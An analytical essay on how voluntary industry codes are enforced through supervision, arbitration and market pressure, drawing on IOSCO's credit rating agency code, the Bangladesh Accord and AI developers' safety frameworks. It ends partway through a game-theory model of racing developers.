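# Enforcing voluntary industry codes: regulators, arbitration and market pressure, from credit rating to AI safety frameworks

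## What a voluntary code is and three ways to enforce it

A voluntary code is a published set of rules that a firm or an industry adopts although no law requires it to. Advertisers, chemical manufacturers, credit rating agencies and, since 2023, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have all published such codes. They want to reassure customers or settle on a common practice, and sometimes they hope to avoid legislation. A code matters most when following it costs the firm money, but the firm may then have only its own promise to keep it from breaking the rules.

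In October 2004 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a worldwide forum of securities regulators, put this problem to the public. It had drafted a code for credit rating agencies, the firms that publish opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. In the consultation draft of IOSCO's *Code of Conduct Fundamentals for Credit Rating Agencies* (2004), a task force of regulators asked how best to enforce compliance, given that laws and markets differ from country to country. It listed three proposals:

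- "direct regulatory oversight";
- "an outside arbitration body (such as the International Chamber of Commerce)", which would determine whether an agency was in compliance with the code;
- "market mechanisms".

The first way is supervision, in which a public authority enforces the code and can inspect firms, issue orders and impose fines. The second is outside arbitration, in which a private body rules on whether the firm has kept its code, and the firm has agreed in advance to accept the ruling. The International Chamber of Commerce runs one of the best-known arbitration courts for commercial disputes. The third is market pressure, in which the firm loses customers, capital, insurance or staff after a breach becomes known.

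The task force also invited other ideas. It said any proposal had to help protect investors, keep markets fair, efficient and transparent, and reduce systemic risk. It treated the three proposals as compatible, and a national regulator could combine them or write the code into its own rules.

### Why rating agencies had a code at all

Lenders charge more interest when they cannot tell how risky a borrower is, so a rating they trust lowers the borrower's costs. According to IOSCO's *Report on the Activities of Credit Rating Agencies* (2003), a lead analyst at the largest agencies collects information, usually meets the borrower's senior management, and takes a recommendation to a committee, which decides by simple majority. The borrower typically hears the result before the public does and can ask the committee to reconsider. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch dominated the international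 business at the time.

Investors originally paid for credit ratings through subscriptions. By the mid-1970s the largest agencies had begun to charge borrowers instead, partly because they found it hard to keep ratings from non-subscribers, and partly because users wanted more thorough and expensive analysis. This arrangement is called issuer-pays, because the borrower that issues the debt pays for the rating. Executives of Moody's and Fitch testified that about 90 percent of revenue came from issuers, according to the *Report on the Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies* (2003) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator. Issuer-pays creates a conflict of interest, because an agency that depends on borrowers' fees has a reason to rate them generously and avoid awkward questions. The agencies answered that a reputation for lenient ratings would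 ruin their business, and that no single client mattered much to them. Standard & Poor's said its largest client accounted for roughly 2 percent of its ratings revenue.

On 8 November 2001 the American energy company Enron disclosed that it had overstated its earnings by more than half a billion dollars since 1997. According to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rating the Raters*, Moody's and Standard & Poor's kept Enron's debt at investment grade, the band for good credit risks, until 28 November, when its shares traded at just over a dollar. Enron was bankrupt four days later. Critics made similar complaints about late warnings after WorldCom and Parmalat collapsed.

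Judging the code that followed requires knowing what had gone wrong. The committee's staff found the agencies "dismally lax". According to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Financial Oversight of Enron*, analysts did not ask probing questions, generally accepted what Enron's officials told them, and at Standard & Poor's had not read the company's proxy statement, the document that shareholders receive before a vote. But as the SEC noted, the staff concluded that Moody's decision of 8 November not to cut Enron to junk rested on new information from financial institutions and others, rather than on improper pressure. Enron was therefore evidence of poor diligence, but harm from the issuer-pays model remained a well-founded suspicion.

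Most of the regulators on IOSCO's task force reported that no authority in their country specifically oversaw rating agencies, although laws against fraud and market manipulation applied to them. In the United States, regulatory exemptions and the constitutional protection of free speech limited the agencies' liability for being wrong. The Senate staff wanted the SEC to set standards of performance and training and to monitor compliance. IOSCO took a milder first step, publishing a set of broad principles in September 2003. David Knott, chair of IOSCO's Technical Committee, said in the release (IOSCO 2003) that the agencies were in the spotlight, "fairly or not", after "recent high-profile corporate scandals". Some commenters, including several of the agencies, then suggested a more detailed code.

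### What IOSCO chose

The final text was published on 23 December 2004 and set out 52 measures. Some are easy to check, such as the rule that employees directly involved in a rating should not discuss fees with the borrower. Others are closer to aspirations, such as devoting "sufficient resources" to high-quality assessments.

Under the December 2004 version of IOSCO's *Code of Conduct Fundamentals for Credit Rating Agencies*, each agency writes and publishes its own code instead of signing IOSCO's, and discloses how that code deals with each IOSCO provision. Where its code departs from a provision, the agency should explain where and why, and how the departure still achieves the provision's purpose. This approach is called "comply or explain". The October draft did not include the duty to explain departures. Market participants and regulators can then draw their own conclusions from the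 disclosures and are left "to react accordingly".

IOSCO's code counts a departure with an explanation as compliance, as Moody's handling of one provision shows. IOSCO wanted each agency to disclose, for any rated client that also bought other services such as consulting, the ratio of those other fees to its rating fees. Moody's did not disclose this ratio for each client. A later review (IOSCO, 2007) records its explanation that such fees came to less than 1 percent of what it received from issuers overall, and that it kept its consulting staff apart from its analysts. Investors could accept that explanation or hold it against Moody's, but Moody's had not breached the code.

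By December, the text no longer mentioned arbitration. Supervision remained only as a reminder that national law takes precedence and may include direct regulation of the agencies. Roel Campos, the SEC commissioner who led the task force, credited the disclosure-based approach to the public comments, which came in 39 letters according to IOSCO's *Task Force Of Securities Regulators From Major Markets Agrees On Code* (2004). In the release issued with the final code, he also argued that this approach was "more flexible and more effectively enforced" than a universal code for every agency to sign (IOSCO, 2004).

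Comply or explain does give agencies flexibility, but the claim about enforcement is harder to accept, because the method only compares an agency's published code with IOSCO's. It can expose an agency that leaves out a rule, but not one that copies the rule and then ignores it. IOSCO more or less conceded this in its 2007 review, which distinguished three levels of enforcement. IOSCO could check for itself whether agencies had published suitable codes. It left the market to decide whether departures mattered, and it left national regulators to find out, under their own laws, whether agencies did what their codes said. IOSCO said it had neither the resources nor the legal authority for a full assessment at this third level.

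### What enforcement requires

Enforcing a voluntary code by any route requires four steps. The rule must be clear enough to distinguish a breach from a disagreement, someone must detect the conduct, someone must find that it broke the rule after hearing the firm's side, and a sanction must follow. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a similar scheme from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which accountability requires information about conduct, a body to which the firm must justify itself, and the power to impose consequences. For a voluntary code, it helps to treat the clear rule as a separate first step because the firm usually drafts it.

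| Route | Clear rule | Detection | Finding of breach | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | The authority can clarify the code or replace it with rules of its own | Inspections and demands for documents | The authority decides, usually with appeal to a court | Orders and fines |
| Outside arbitration | The arbitrator interprets the code as written | Little of its own; someone must bring a complaint and evidence | The ruling | Whatever the firm agreed to in advance, plus publicity |
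| Market pressure | Each reader interprets the code | Disclosures, the press, staff who speak out | None in common; each customer or investor decides alone | Lost business, dearer capital or insurance, departing staff |

Supervision is the only route that supplies all four steps, at least on paper, but a regulator with the power to inspect may not use it. According to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, the SEC reviewed 17 percent of public companies' annual reports in 2001, and it had not reviewed Enron's in the years before the company collapsed. Outside arbitration is strongest on the finding, the only task IOSCO spelled out for it. IOSCO's consultation left open who could bring a complaint and what would happen to an agency that lost. Market pressure can impose a very large sanction without any law or budget, but only if people learn of the breach, roughly agree on what it means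 and have an alternative.

Whether all this is enough to keep a firm to its code can be put as a single inequality, which applies the economist Gary Becker's approach to crime, from 1968, to a broken promise. A firm that weighs only money keeps its code when

G < pL + qF

where:

- G is what the firm gains from the breach;
- p is the chance that the market learns of it;
- L is what the firm then loses in the market, through customers, capital, insurance and staff, for as long as the loss lasts;
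- q is the chance that someone imposes a penalty;
- F is the size of the penalty.

The term pL is the expected market loss and qF the expected penalty. Market pressure works through pL and supervision mostly through qF. Arbitration can act on both, since a ruling may require a payment and may also give customers new information. The sum holds even if the two chances are not independent, and in practice they will often move together, because fines attract press coverage and scandals draw regulators' attention. When Andrew Sheng, then chairman of IOSCO's Technical Committee, predicted in the December release that non-compliance "would undoubtedly have an adverse impact" on an agency, he was in effect relying on pL alone to be large enough.

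The chance q depends on several steps. Suppose a regulator detects half of all breaches, proves half of those it detects, and imposes a fine in four out of five cases it proves. Then q is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.2, and the fine must exceed five times the gain to deter anyone by itself. A regulator that is weaker at any one of these steps needs a larger fine.

Assuming that the firm weighs only money is a strong assumption. Managers may keep a code because they believe in it, or because they fear the harm it is there to prevent. They may also break it without making any calculation, by accident or by misreading it in a way that suits them. The inequality also leaves out the harm to outsiders. A breach that gains a firm little, and that a modest fine would deter, can still do enormous damage to other people.

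### Safety frameworks for AI

The AI industry's voluntary codes are called safety frameworks. A developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) states in its framework which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do before training or releasing a model that has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Rost describes such voluntary commitments as the mechanism that governs the most capable AI systems in practice.

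A typical framework names a few areas of danger, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and describes the tests that would show a model is dangerous in each. It then ties safeguards to the results, such as tighter security against theft of the model or filters that stop users from obtaining harmful help. The developer both writes and interprets these provisions, so a company with a product to launch decides whether a test result crosses a threshold. It can also amend the text, as several developers have done. Rating agencies wrote their own codes too, but they wrote them against IOSCO's 52 measures, so a reader could compare the two. The Seoul commitments are a much less detailed common text, which makes it harder to tell what a given framework has left out.

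### Firm A

An invented case lets us compare the three routes on the same facts. Firm A is an AI developer with a yearly turnover of $10 billion and a yearly profit of $1 billion. In its safety framework, it promises that an outside organisation will test each new model's cyber safeguards, which are meant to stop people from using the model for hacking, before the model goes on sale. Firm A releases a model without the test and gains $300 million by reaching the market three weeks ahead of a rival.

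Firm A's promise is clearer than most provisions in real frameworks, because the test either took place before the release or did not. This makes Firm A an easy case at the first step. Detection is harder, because only Firm A's own staff are certain to know that the test is missing, and customers who use the model see no sign of it. There may also be no victim with a reason to complain, since the facts don't establish whether anyone was harmed.

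In the inequality, G is $300 million, which is 3 percent of Firm A's turnover and 30 percent of its yearly profit. If the market has an even chance of finding out and there is no penalty, the reaction of customers and investors together must cost Firm A more than $600 million. If the market does not react and q is 0.2, as in the regulator's example, the fine must exceed $1.5 billion, or a year and a half of profit. If the firm faces both a market loss and a fine, each can be smaller. With an even chance of a $200 million market loss and q still at 0.2, a fine of just over $1 billion would be enough.

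## The case for market pressure

Several trade bodies whose members paid for or relied on credit ratings wanted the market to enforce IOSCO's code. Three of them represented corporate treasurers, who manage a company's cash and borrowing and so deal with rating agencies directly: the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP) in the United States, the Association Française des Trésoriers d'Entreprise (AFTE) in France and the Association of Corporate Treasurers (ACT) in Britain. Their *Comments on IOSCO October 2004 draft* (2004) called the market "the ultimate and best regulator" of rating agencies, provided it was competitive. The three associations saw no need for an arbitration body and did not want more countries to start regulating. They expected borrowers and investors to comment publicly on how the agencies behaved, and perhaps over time to move to the ones that kept good codes.

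The Bond Market Association took nearly the same position. According to Euromoney's *Bond Market Association welcomes code of conduct for credit rating agencies*, it wanted to rely on market mechanisms together with appeal and complaint procedures that each agency would write into its own code. When IOSCO published the final text that December, it reported that Andrew Sheng believed there would be "sufficient market pressure" for full compliance. He expected most agencies to comply to gain an advantage over their competitors.

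The argument then moved to Europe, where the Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR) was preparing advice on whether the European Union should regulate the agencies. Banking associations from Europe, the United States, Canada and Australia predicted in the International Banking Federation's *Comment on CESR's Consultation Paper on possible measures concerning Credit Rating Agencies* (2005) that market sanctions would usually be "more intimidating" than anything the authorities could impose.

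### Why they trusted the market

Supporters of market pressure trusted it mainly because a rating agency's business depends on its reputation, as the agencies themselves had argued. In ACT and AFTE's *Comments in response to Consultation paper (CESR/04-612b)* (2005), the British and French treasurers described a reputation for fair ratings as the agency's "unique selling proposition". They also disputed the assumption that companies want the highest possible rating. A company that borrows repeatedly will pay more later if an agency has to correct an overly generous rating, so a sensible treasurer would prefer a rating that lasts.

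If that is right, the issuer-pays model is less dangerous than it looks. The argument is strongest for a healthy company that expects to borrow for decades. It is weaker for a company close to collapse, such as Enron in November 2001, which had little reason to worry about its borrowing costs in 2005.

Treasurers also had more direct leverage over the agencies. Borrowers give them business plans, forecasts and other confidential information, and AFP, AFTE and ACT pointed out that an agency that misused this information would soon stop receiving it. A borrower whose information is misused can find out fairly easily and retaliate.

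They also thought that the people who use ratings judge them better than officials do. Five associations of securities firms warned in the International Securities Market Association and others' *Response to CESR's consultation on its technical advice to the European Commission* that official rules on rating methods would lag behind the markets, and that investors might suspect governments of pressuring the agencies that rated government debt. ACT and AFTE wanted agencies to try any number of methods and let the market decide which survived. They doubted that compulsory procedures would achieve much, since people acting in bad faith would adopt them and then "ignore them at their convenience". This is a fair objection to rules on paper, but it applies equally to a voluntary code.

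National regulation seemed a poor fit for such an international business. The same treasurers gave the example of a bond listed in Luxembourg, issued by a Dutch subsidiary and guaranteed by its Belgian parent. Analysts in Germany and France might assess the bond for a rating published in London. If each country wrote its own rules, an agency could face several sets for a single rating, and investors could no longer assume that ratings meant the same thing everywhere.

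Their last argument was that official approval protects established firms. The SEC recognised certain agencies as "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", and many American rules depended on these agencies' ratings. The main test for recognition seemed to be whether the market already accepted an agency's ratings, but a newcomer needed recognition to gain that acceptance. The International Securities Market Association and others thought that abolishing this system, or opening it to new agencies under clear criteria, would do more for competition than anything else. They urged Europe not to write ratings into any more of its laws, because a government that makes ratings compulsory soon has to decide which agencies' ratings qualify.

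### The conditions they attached

These groups all accepted some role for regulators. AFP, AFTE and ACT assumed that ordinary securities and competition law would apply, that regulators would keep barriers to new agencies low, and that borrowers and investors would be experienced. They also conceded that regulators might need to act if agencies rejected sensible codes or committed "repeated abuse over an extended period", but did not specify how much abuse or how long a period. Two of the three associations later asked CESR to wait "a couple of years" before considering regulation.

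Competition was the hardest condition to meet. ACT and AFTE admitted that competition was limited because so few agencies had worldwide credibility. They complained that companies had to accept the agencies' standard contracts and struggled to negotiate the level of service. They thought existing competition law could deal with this, and that borrowers acting together could use the press to pressure an agency. The International Banking Federation denied that there was too little competition. It said there were few agencies because building a reputation takes years, and asked why a borrower would pay an agency that nobody knew. But if a new agency needs years to become credible, a borrower who is unhappy with the existing ones has almost no alternative in the meantime.

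The securities firms acknowledged that the threat of regulation had partly motivated the agencies to regulate themselves. They also wanted each agency's external auditor to verify the agency's statement about how far it followed IOSCO's code. So even strong supporters of the market approach relied on some government pressure and outside checking.

### Why a reputation can keep a promise

Economists had already worked out when a firm will stay honest to protect its reputation. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Klein and Leffler considered a firm whose promises about quality no court will enforce. Its managers care only about money, and its customers cannot fully judge the product before they buy it. The firm can therefore sell a cheap version at the price of a good one, but only once, because customers talk to each other and by the next period they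 all know and refuse to trust the firm again.

Klein and Leffler showed that even such complete punishment is not enough to keep a firm honest under textbook competition. The price falls to the cost of production, so an honest firm earns no more than it could elsewhere. It loses nothing when its customers leave, so it does better by cheating. Customers foresee this and will not pay for high quality, so nobody supplies it. A price above the competitive level solves the problem by giving the honest firm a continuing extra profit, or rent, that it would lose by cheating.

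Let R be the yearly rent from honest sales, C the profit from a single year of cheating, and r the yearly rate at which the firm discounts future money. The firm keeps its promise when

R/r > C/(1 + r)

The left side is today's value of receiving R every year forever, and the right side is today's value of receiving C once, at the end of the year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, cheating pays only if C is more than eleven times R, the honest yearly rent.

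This theory partly conflicts with the treasurers' call for more competition. Customers need alternatives to punish a firm, but the firm also needs profits worth protecting, and competition that removed those profits would remove its reason to behave well. The bankers' picture of a few agencies, each with a valuable name, is closer to what Klein and Leffler's theory requires, but it gives customers fewer alternatives.

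Dittrich (2007), in *The Credit Rating Industry*, also treats reputation as central to the rating business. He distinguishes two reasons for buying a rating: it may give investors information about the borrower, or it may serve as a licence that official rules require. A bad reputation directly reduces a rating's value as information, but a borrower who needs an approved rating may still buy one that few people believe. This further supports the securities firms' warning about writing ratings into law, since every such rule makes it harder for customers to leave an agency with a bad reputation.

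Klein and Leffler's result also depends on news travelling perfectly. They noted that cheating becomes more profitable when customers communicate less well, when new and uninformed customers arrive, or when old ones forget. If customers cannot tell which firm made the product, the damage spreads across the whole industry and the guilty firm bears only part of it. The same could happen in AI, where many people use a model inside another company's product and may not know who trained it.

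### Firm A and its customers

Under Klein and Leffler's assumptions, Firm A would never skip the outside test. Every customer would find out and leave for good, costing the firm $1 billion a year. At a 10 percent discount rate, that loss has a present value of $10 billion, compared with the $300 million the firm would gain by skipping the test.

A more modest reaction gives a much closer result. Suppose that if customers learn of the missing test, enough of them leave to cut Firm A's profit by 20 percent for three years. It then loses $200 million in each year, and since later losses count for less,

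L = 200/1.1 + 200/1.1² + 200/1.1³ ≈ $497 million

Without a penalty, Firm A keeps its promise only if p × 497 is greater than 300, so the chance that customers find out about a breach must exceed about 60 percent. That is a high chance for one that customers cannot see themselves.

A 20 percent fall in Firm A's profit is $200 million, or 2 percent of its turnover. If the firm's costs stayed the same when customers left, losing 2 percent of its sales would cause that fall. If it saved half of each lost dollar in running costs, it would have to lose 4 percent. A few large customers could cause a loss of that size by themselves, which helps the case for market pressure.

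But customers need another model to move to. If half of the business that would have left stays because no rival offers anything comparable, the loss falls to 10 percent of profit, or about $249 million over the three years. This is less than the gain, so Firm A would break its promise even if it knew everyone would find out.

| Fall in yearly profit | Duration | Market loss (L) | Chance of discovery needed to deter |
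|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 years | $995 million | 30% |
| 20% | 5 years | $758 million | 40% |
| 20% | 3 years | $497 million | 60% |
| 15% | 3 years | $373 million | 80% |
| 10% | 3 years | $249 million | Certainty is not enough |
| 20% | 1 year | $182 million | Certainty is not enough |

If the reaction lasts three years, it must cost Firm A at least 12 percent of its profit to have any chance of deterring the firm by itself. More rivals would not necessarily help, because Firm A's gain from the breach comes from having a competitor three weeks behind. A tighter race makes it easier for customers to leave, but it may also make an early launch more valuable.

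Impatience weakens the deterrent too. A firm that is short of cash, or believes the next year will decide who wins the market, cares less about later profits. At a discount rate of 50 percent, the 20 percent loss over three years has a present value of only $281 million, and Firm A would skip the test.

### Market governance for AI

A modern version of the treasurers' argument is that giving customers and investors better information could raise these numbers. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) proposes four mechanisms: insurance, auditing with certification, procurement standards, and due diligence by investors. All four would draw on standard disclosures that let outsiders compare developers.

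They express the incentive as a risk-adjusted value,

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return on an investment, σ(X) measures how uncertain the return is, and λ is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. Take an investment with an expected return of $100 million, a σ of $40 million and a λ of 0.5. It is worth $80 million to the investor. If an audit halves the uncertainty, the value rises to $90 million, and the developer can raise money on better terms without promising a higher return.

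The disclosure proposals include regular reports on the scale, frequency and results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. If firms also had to state on the standard form whether an outside organisation had tested the cyber safeguards before release, Firm A would have to admit the breach, leave the answer blank or lie. An honest answer, or a blank that readers noticed, would bring p close to 1. In the basic case of a 20 percent loss for three years, that would be enough to deter Firm A.

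Procurement could work even earlier. The American defence department has developed a certification scheme that sets three levels of cybersecurity for its suppliers and checks whether they comply. If Firm A's largest customers likewise refused to buy a model without proof of the outside test, an early launch would win fewer sales during those three weeks. This would reduce the gain from the breach as well as increase the loss.

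On certification, Tomei and colleagues cite the video-call company Zoom. When its use surged during the COVID-19 pandemic and its security came under scrutiny, Zoom hired the security firms Trail of Bits and NCC Group to examine its systems, and then strengthened its encryption. Tomei and colleagues also want to summarize complicated AI risks in a few measures that non-specialists can use, as credit ratings do for debt. This could bring back the old conflict of interest, because private auditors and certifiers often sell their services to the firms they assess.

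Their example of investor pressure is BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. The company lost $105 billion in market value, and they credit investors with pushing it towards fuller disclosure and better oversight. But they also report that BP paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements. Shareholders were reacting in part to what courts and governments would make the company pay, so BP is weak evidence for what a market can do alone.

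Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. They acknowledge that investors who are overly enthusiastic about AI may accept too much risk, and that inconsistent measures could encourage "safety washing", where firms look careful but aren't. Insurers struggle to assess opaque models, and a fault in one widely used model could cause losses in many industries at once. Strict procurement rules can also shut out smaller suppliers. Tomei and colleagues cite research in which a 200 percent rise in compliance costs cuts a startup's operating margin from 13 percent to minus 7 percent, and they recommend lighter disclosure duties for small firms. The treasurers wanted both informed customers and easy entry for new competitors, but these aims can conflict because the paperwork needed to inform customers can keep new firms out.

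### Harm to people who are not customers

Better information does not help if the people who receive it have little reason to act. In Klein and Leffler's model, the customer who gets a bad product is also the one who leaves. Firm A's customers may have no complaint, since they get an AI model that works as well as they hoped, three weeks early. But if hackers use the AI model to attack a hospital, that hospital may never have bought anything from Firm A, in which case it has no business to take elsewhere.

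Credit rating has a partial remedy for this problem. Under issuer-pays, investors do not pay the agency either, but if they stop believing its ratings, they will charge the borrowers it rates more interest, which gives those borrowers a reason to look for another agency. Victims of a cyberattack cannot put similar pressure on the businesses that use Firm A's model, unless those businesses care about the harm or fear being partly blamed for it.

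The risk-adjusted value also leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately adds it, because E(X) counts only the investor's own returns. Suppose skipping the test adds a 1 percent chance of an attack that costs outsiders $50 billion. The expected harm is then $500 million, which exceeds Firm A's gain of $300 million, but the firm's calculation includes none of it unless customers, investors or staff choose to act on the outsiders' behalf.

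## The case for outside arbitration

A contract could give the victims of a cyberattack, or an organisation acting for them, the right to complain about Firm A. Arbitration can decide such complaints without a court. Two parties agree in writing, usually in a clause of a larger contract and before any dispute arises, that private arbitrators will settle certain disputes between them. To start a case, the complaining party files a claim. Often each side then names one arbitrator, and those two, or an institution such as the International Chamber of Commerce, choose a third. Arbitrators need not be lawyers, so the parties can pick an engineer or an accountant.

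The arbitrators hear both sides and issue a binding decision, called an award. In most countries the loser cannot appeal merely because the arbitrators misjudged the facts. If the loser refuses to pay, the winner can take the award to a national court. Under the New York Convention of 1958, which more than 170 countries have joined, courts must enforce awards made abroad, with a few exceptions. The winner of a case in Geneva can therefore pursue an American company's assets in New York. A court can refuse enforcement if, for example, the arbitration agreement was invalid, the loser had no proper chance to present its case, the arbitrators ruled on a question nobody had submitted to them, or the award conflicts with the country's public policy.

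Outside arbitration depends on consent. Arbitrators have no power over a firm that never agreed to arbitrate, and they can decide only the questions that the agreement covers.

### A code has no other party

Each party to a contract can bring a claim against the other for breaking it. A firm that publishes a voluntary code usually makes its promise to the public at large, so nobody in particular has that right. To put the code under arbitration, the firm has to choose who can bring claims, and sign a contract with them.

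IOSCO had left open what an outside body would do. The preamble of its draft mentioned one that would "enforce" the code, but IOSCO's question to the public was about determining compliance, which is closer to an audit. Determining compliance requires no complainant or injury, and the finding need not lead to any action.

A few weeks later, CESR took up the same idea in its consultation paper of November 2004, republished online by its successor ESMA (2015). It suggested that "an arbitration court" or the agencies' auditors could judge whether an agency complied. CESR considered this a weak form of enforcement, because the agencies would have to accept the decisions voluntarily and a breach would carry no legally binding sanction. It added that the authorities could appoint such a body and empower it to impose binding sanctions.

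CESR's criticism is right about a panel that only publishes opinions, but it does not apply to ordinary arbitration, where a court can make a firm pay a sum it agreed in advance to pay. Neither IOSCO nor CESR described the contract that would have made this possible, so much of the debate in 2004 was about a vaguer and weaker institution than the one merchants had used for decades.

### What arbitration offers

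Arbitration suits a small, international and technical industry. The International Banking Federation counted roughly 50 rating agencies worldwide, with fewer than a dozen active in the European Union. It argued that the market could easily monitor so few agencies, but a single arbitration panel could also handle them all and get to know the industry well. The federation also noted that the agencies had no formal legal structure at world level. The New York Convention partly fills this gap by making an arbitration award enforceable in many countries. An agency accused in Paris by a German investor might trust a neutral panel more than either country's regulator.

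Private hearings help when the evidence is sensitive. To decide whether a rating agency ignored a warning, arbitrators might have to read a borrower's unpublished business plans. In a case about an AI model's cyber safeguards, they might need to see exactly how testers bypassed them, and those details would also help hackers. But customers cannot react to a ruling they never hear about, so a confidential award may penalize a company without adding to the business it loses.

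A firm can also accept arbitration without new legislation. An arbitration clause makes enforceable the kind of promise that no court enforces in Klein and Leffler's model. Outsiders can also learn something about a firm from its decision to sign, because signing is much riskier for a firm that expects to break its code than for one that expects to keep it. The firms most in need of the clause will therefore probably refuse it, although a refusal may also be informative if competitors have signed.

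### The objections of 2004

The treasurers' associations AFP, AFTE and ACT thought that public comment made arbitration unnecessary. They were confident, for example, that fear of bad publicity would stop an agency from changing its rating methods recklessly. This is plausible, because everyone can see a change of method once the agency publishes it. But an analyst who discusses fees with a borrower in private attracts no comment, because the only people who know about it have no reason to complain.

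The bankers' federation objected that an arbitration court would only move the work to a third party, which would become a kind of regulator, and asked "who is verifying the verifiers?" Regulators and auditors face the same question. Arbitration partly addresses it, since both sides help to choose the arbitrators and a court can set aside an award if the procedure was unfair. However, if a few large agencies were involved in every case, arbitrators who wanted further appointments would have a reason to please them, a conflict of interest similar to the one in the issuer-pays model.

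The Bond Market Association's *Response to CESR's technical advice to the European Commission on possible measures* (2005) raises a more specific worry, that arbitration would destroy the subjective part of a rating. An analyst who may have to defend an opinion before a panel has good reason to stick to formulas and leave out a hunch about the borrower's management, even a valuable one. This is a good argument against letting arbitrators decide whether a rating was correct, but a much weaker one against letting them decide only whether the agency followed its procedures, for instance whether the analyst owned shares in the company. An arbitration clause can be limited to such questions.

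The association also thought the agency itself was best placed to certify its own compliance. Standard & Poor's code already contained the kind of appeal procedure the association favoured, which a borrower would typically use when important new information had come to light.

UNICE (2004), the confederation of European employers, proposed a more detailed plan. Each agency would appoint a senior officer, not involved in the rating, whom companies could approach to appeal. A fresh committee would reconsider the rating, and the agency would regularly publish the appeals and complaints it received. IOSCO would review the arrangement within 24 months and consider formal enforcement if it had failed.

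These procedures are cheaper and faster than arbitration, and publishing the complaints would have given outsiders some evidence. But they were designed mainly for borrowers. A company will appeal a rating it thinks is too low but not one that is undeservedly high, and investors who relied on the high rating cannot appeal. If the procedure had any effect on the general level of ratings, it would probably raise them, as the issuer-pays model already does.

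In March 2005, CESR favoured self-regulation "for the time being", based on IOSCO's code (CESR, 2005). It did not recommend an arbitration body, so credit rating provides no evidence of how outside arbitration would have worked.

### The Bangladesh Accord

One argument for outside arbitration comes from the clothing industry. On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed five garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had visited two of the factories under a voluntary code run by European retailers, but they did not check whether the building was structurally sound.

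Unions and campaigners had wanted a binding contract before the collapse. PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, accepted one in 2012, and the German retailer Tchibo followed. The contract needed four companies to take effect, but no others signed. Within three weeks of the collapse, with the whole industry under scrutiny, H&M and Zara's owner Inditex agreed to a new version, the five-year Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Dozens of brands soon joined them, and more than 200 eventually signed. The other signatories were two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and several Bangladeshi unions.

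The Accord covered roughly 1,600 factories. Independent engineers inspected them and published the results. The brands had to require their suppliers to make repairs by set deadlines, stop buying from those that refused, and agree commercial terms that made the repairs affordable. Any dispute first went to a committee with equal numbers of union and company representatives, chaired by the International Labour Organization. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration and enforce the award in the courts of the company's home country.

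The two federations used the clause twice, filing claims against two global brands in July and October 2016. They accused the brands of failing to make suppliers meet the repair deadlines and failing to make the repairs affordable. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, an intergovernmental organisation, administered both cases and kept the brands' names secret. The brands argued that the claims were premature because the committee had never decided the disputes. The arbitrators rejected this objection in September 2017, and both brands settled within five months. The terms of the first settlement are confidential. In the second, announced in January 2018, the brand agreed to pay $2.3 million: $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union-run fund for supply-chain workers.

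Spread evenly, the $2 million comes to about $13,000 per factory, which would not pay for much structural work. The cases also took well over a year and ended without a ruling on whether either brand had broken its promise. But they showed that a union could take a large company to arbitration over a safety promise and get money for repairs, which nobody could have done under the retailers' earlier code.

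The Accord's own figures suggest that factories had fixed about 85 percent of the hazards found in the first inspections by the time the agreement ended in May 2018, and more than 90 percent about two years later. How much of this the arbitration clause achieved is unclear. The more than 200 signatory brands faced only two claims between them in five years. The clause could still have influenced brands that never faced a claim, but so could the published inspection reports, which let journalists and unions follow each factory. The factories were not parties to the contract, and they made repairs because refusing could lose them all the signatories' orders at once.

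A rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, provides a rough comparison. Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies formed it in 2013. Like the Accord, it inspected factories and cut off those that failed to make repairs, but it gave unions no right to take its members to arbitration. When it closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93 percent of the required repairs. The two schemes covered partly different factories and each counted its own progress, so the percentages cannot be compared closely. The Alliance might also have achieved less without the Accord operating alongside it. Even so, the comparison suggests that inspections and the buyers' power over factories accounted for most of the repairs. The Accord's arbitration clause added a way to act against the buyers.

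The next Accord, which took effect in 2018, kept the arbitration clause, named The Hague as the seat and specified the rules of procedure, which the original had left open to dispute. In 2020 a new council, run jointly by factory owners, brands and unions, took over the inspections in Bangladesh. An international version of the Accord followed in 2021, also with binding arbitration, and has since expanded to Pakistan.

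### A pact between racing developers

PVH's condition that four companies had to sign reflects the risk that a firm accepting costly safety rules will lose ground to competitors that don't. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses evolutionary game theory to study whether a voluntary pact could solve this problem for AI. In such models, firms copy the strategies of more successful firms, and the researcher calculates which strategies spread.

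Two developers race for a prize B. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves s times as fast. The race takes W rounds at the safe speed, and two developers who finish together share the prize. An unsafe developer risks a disaster, with probability d, that wipes out all its gains. When the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, each developer's average payoff per round is approximately:

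| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | B/2W | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | (1 − d)sB/W | (1 − d)sB/2W |

Both developers do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe when

d > 1 − 1/s

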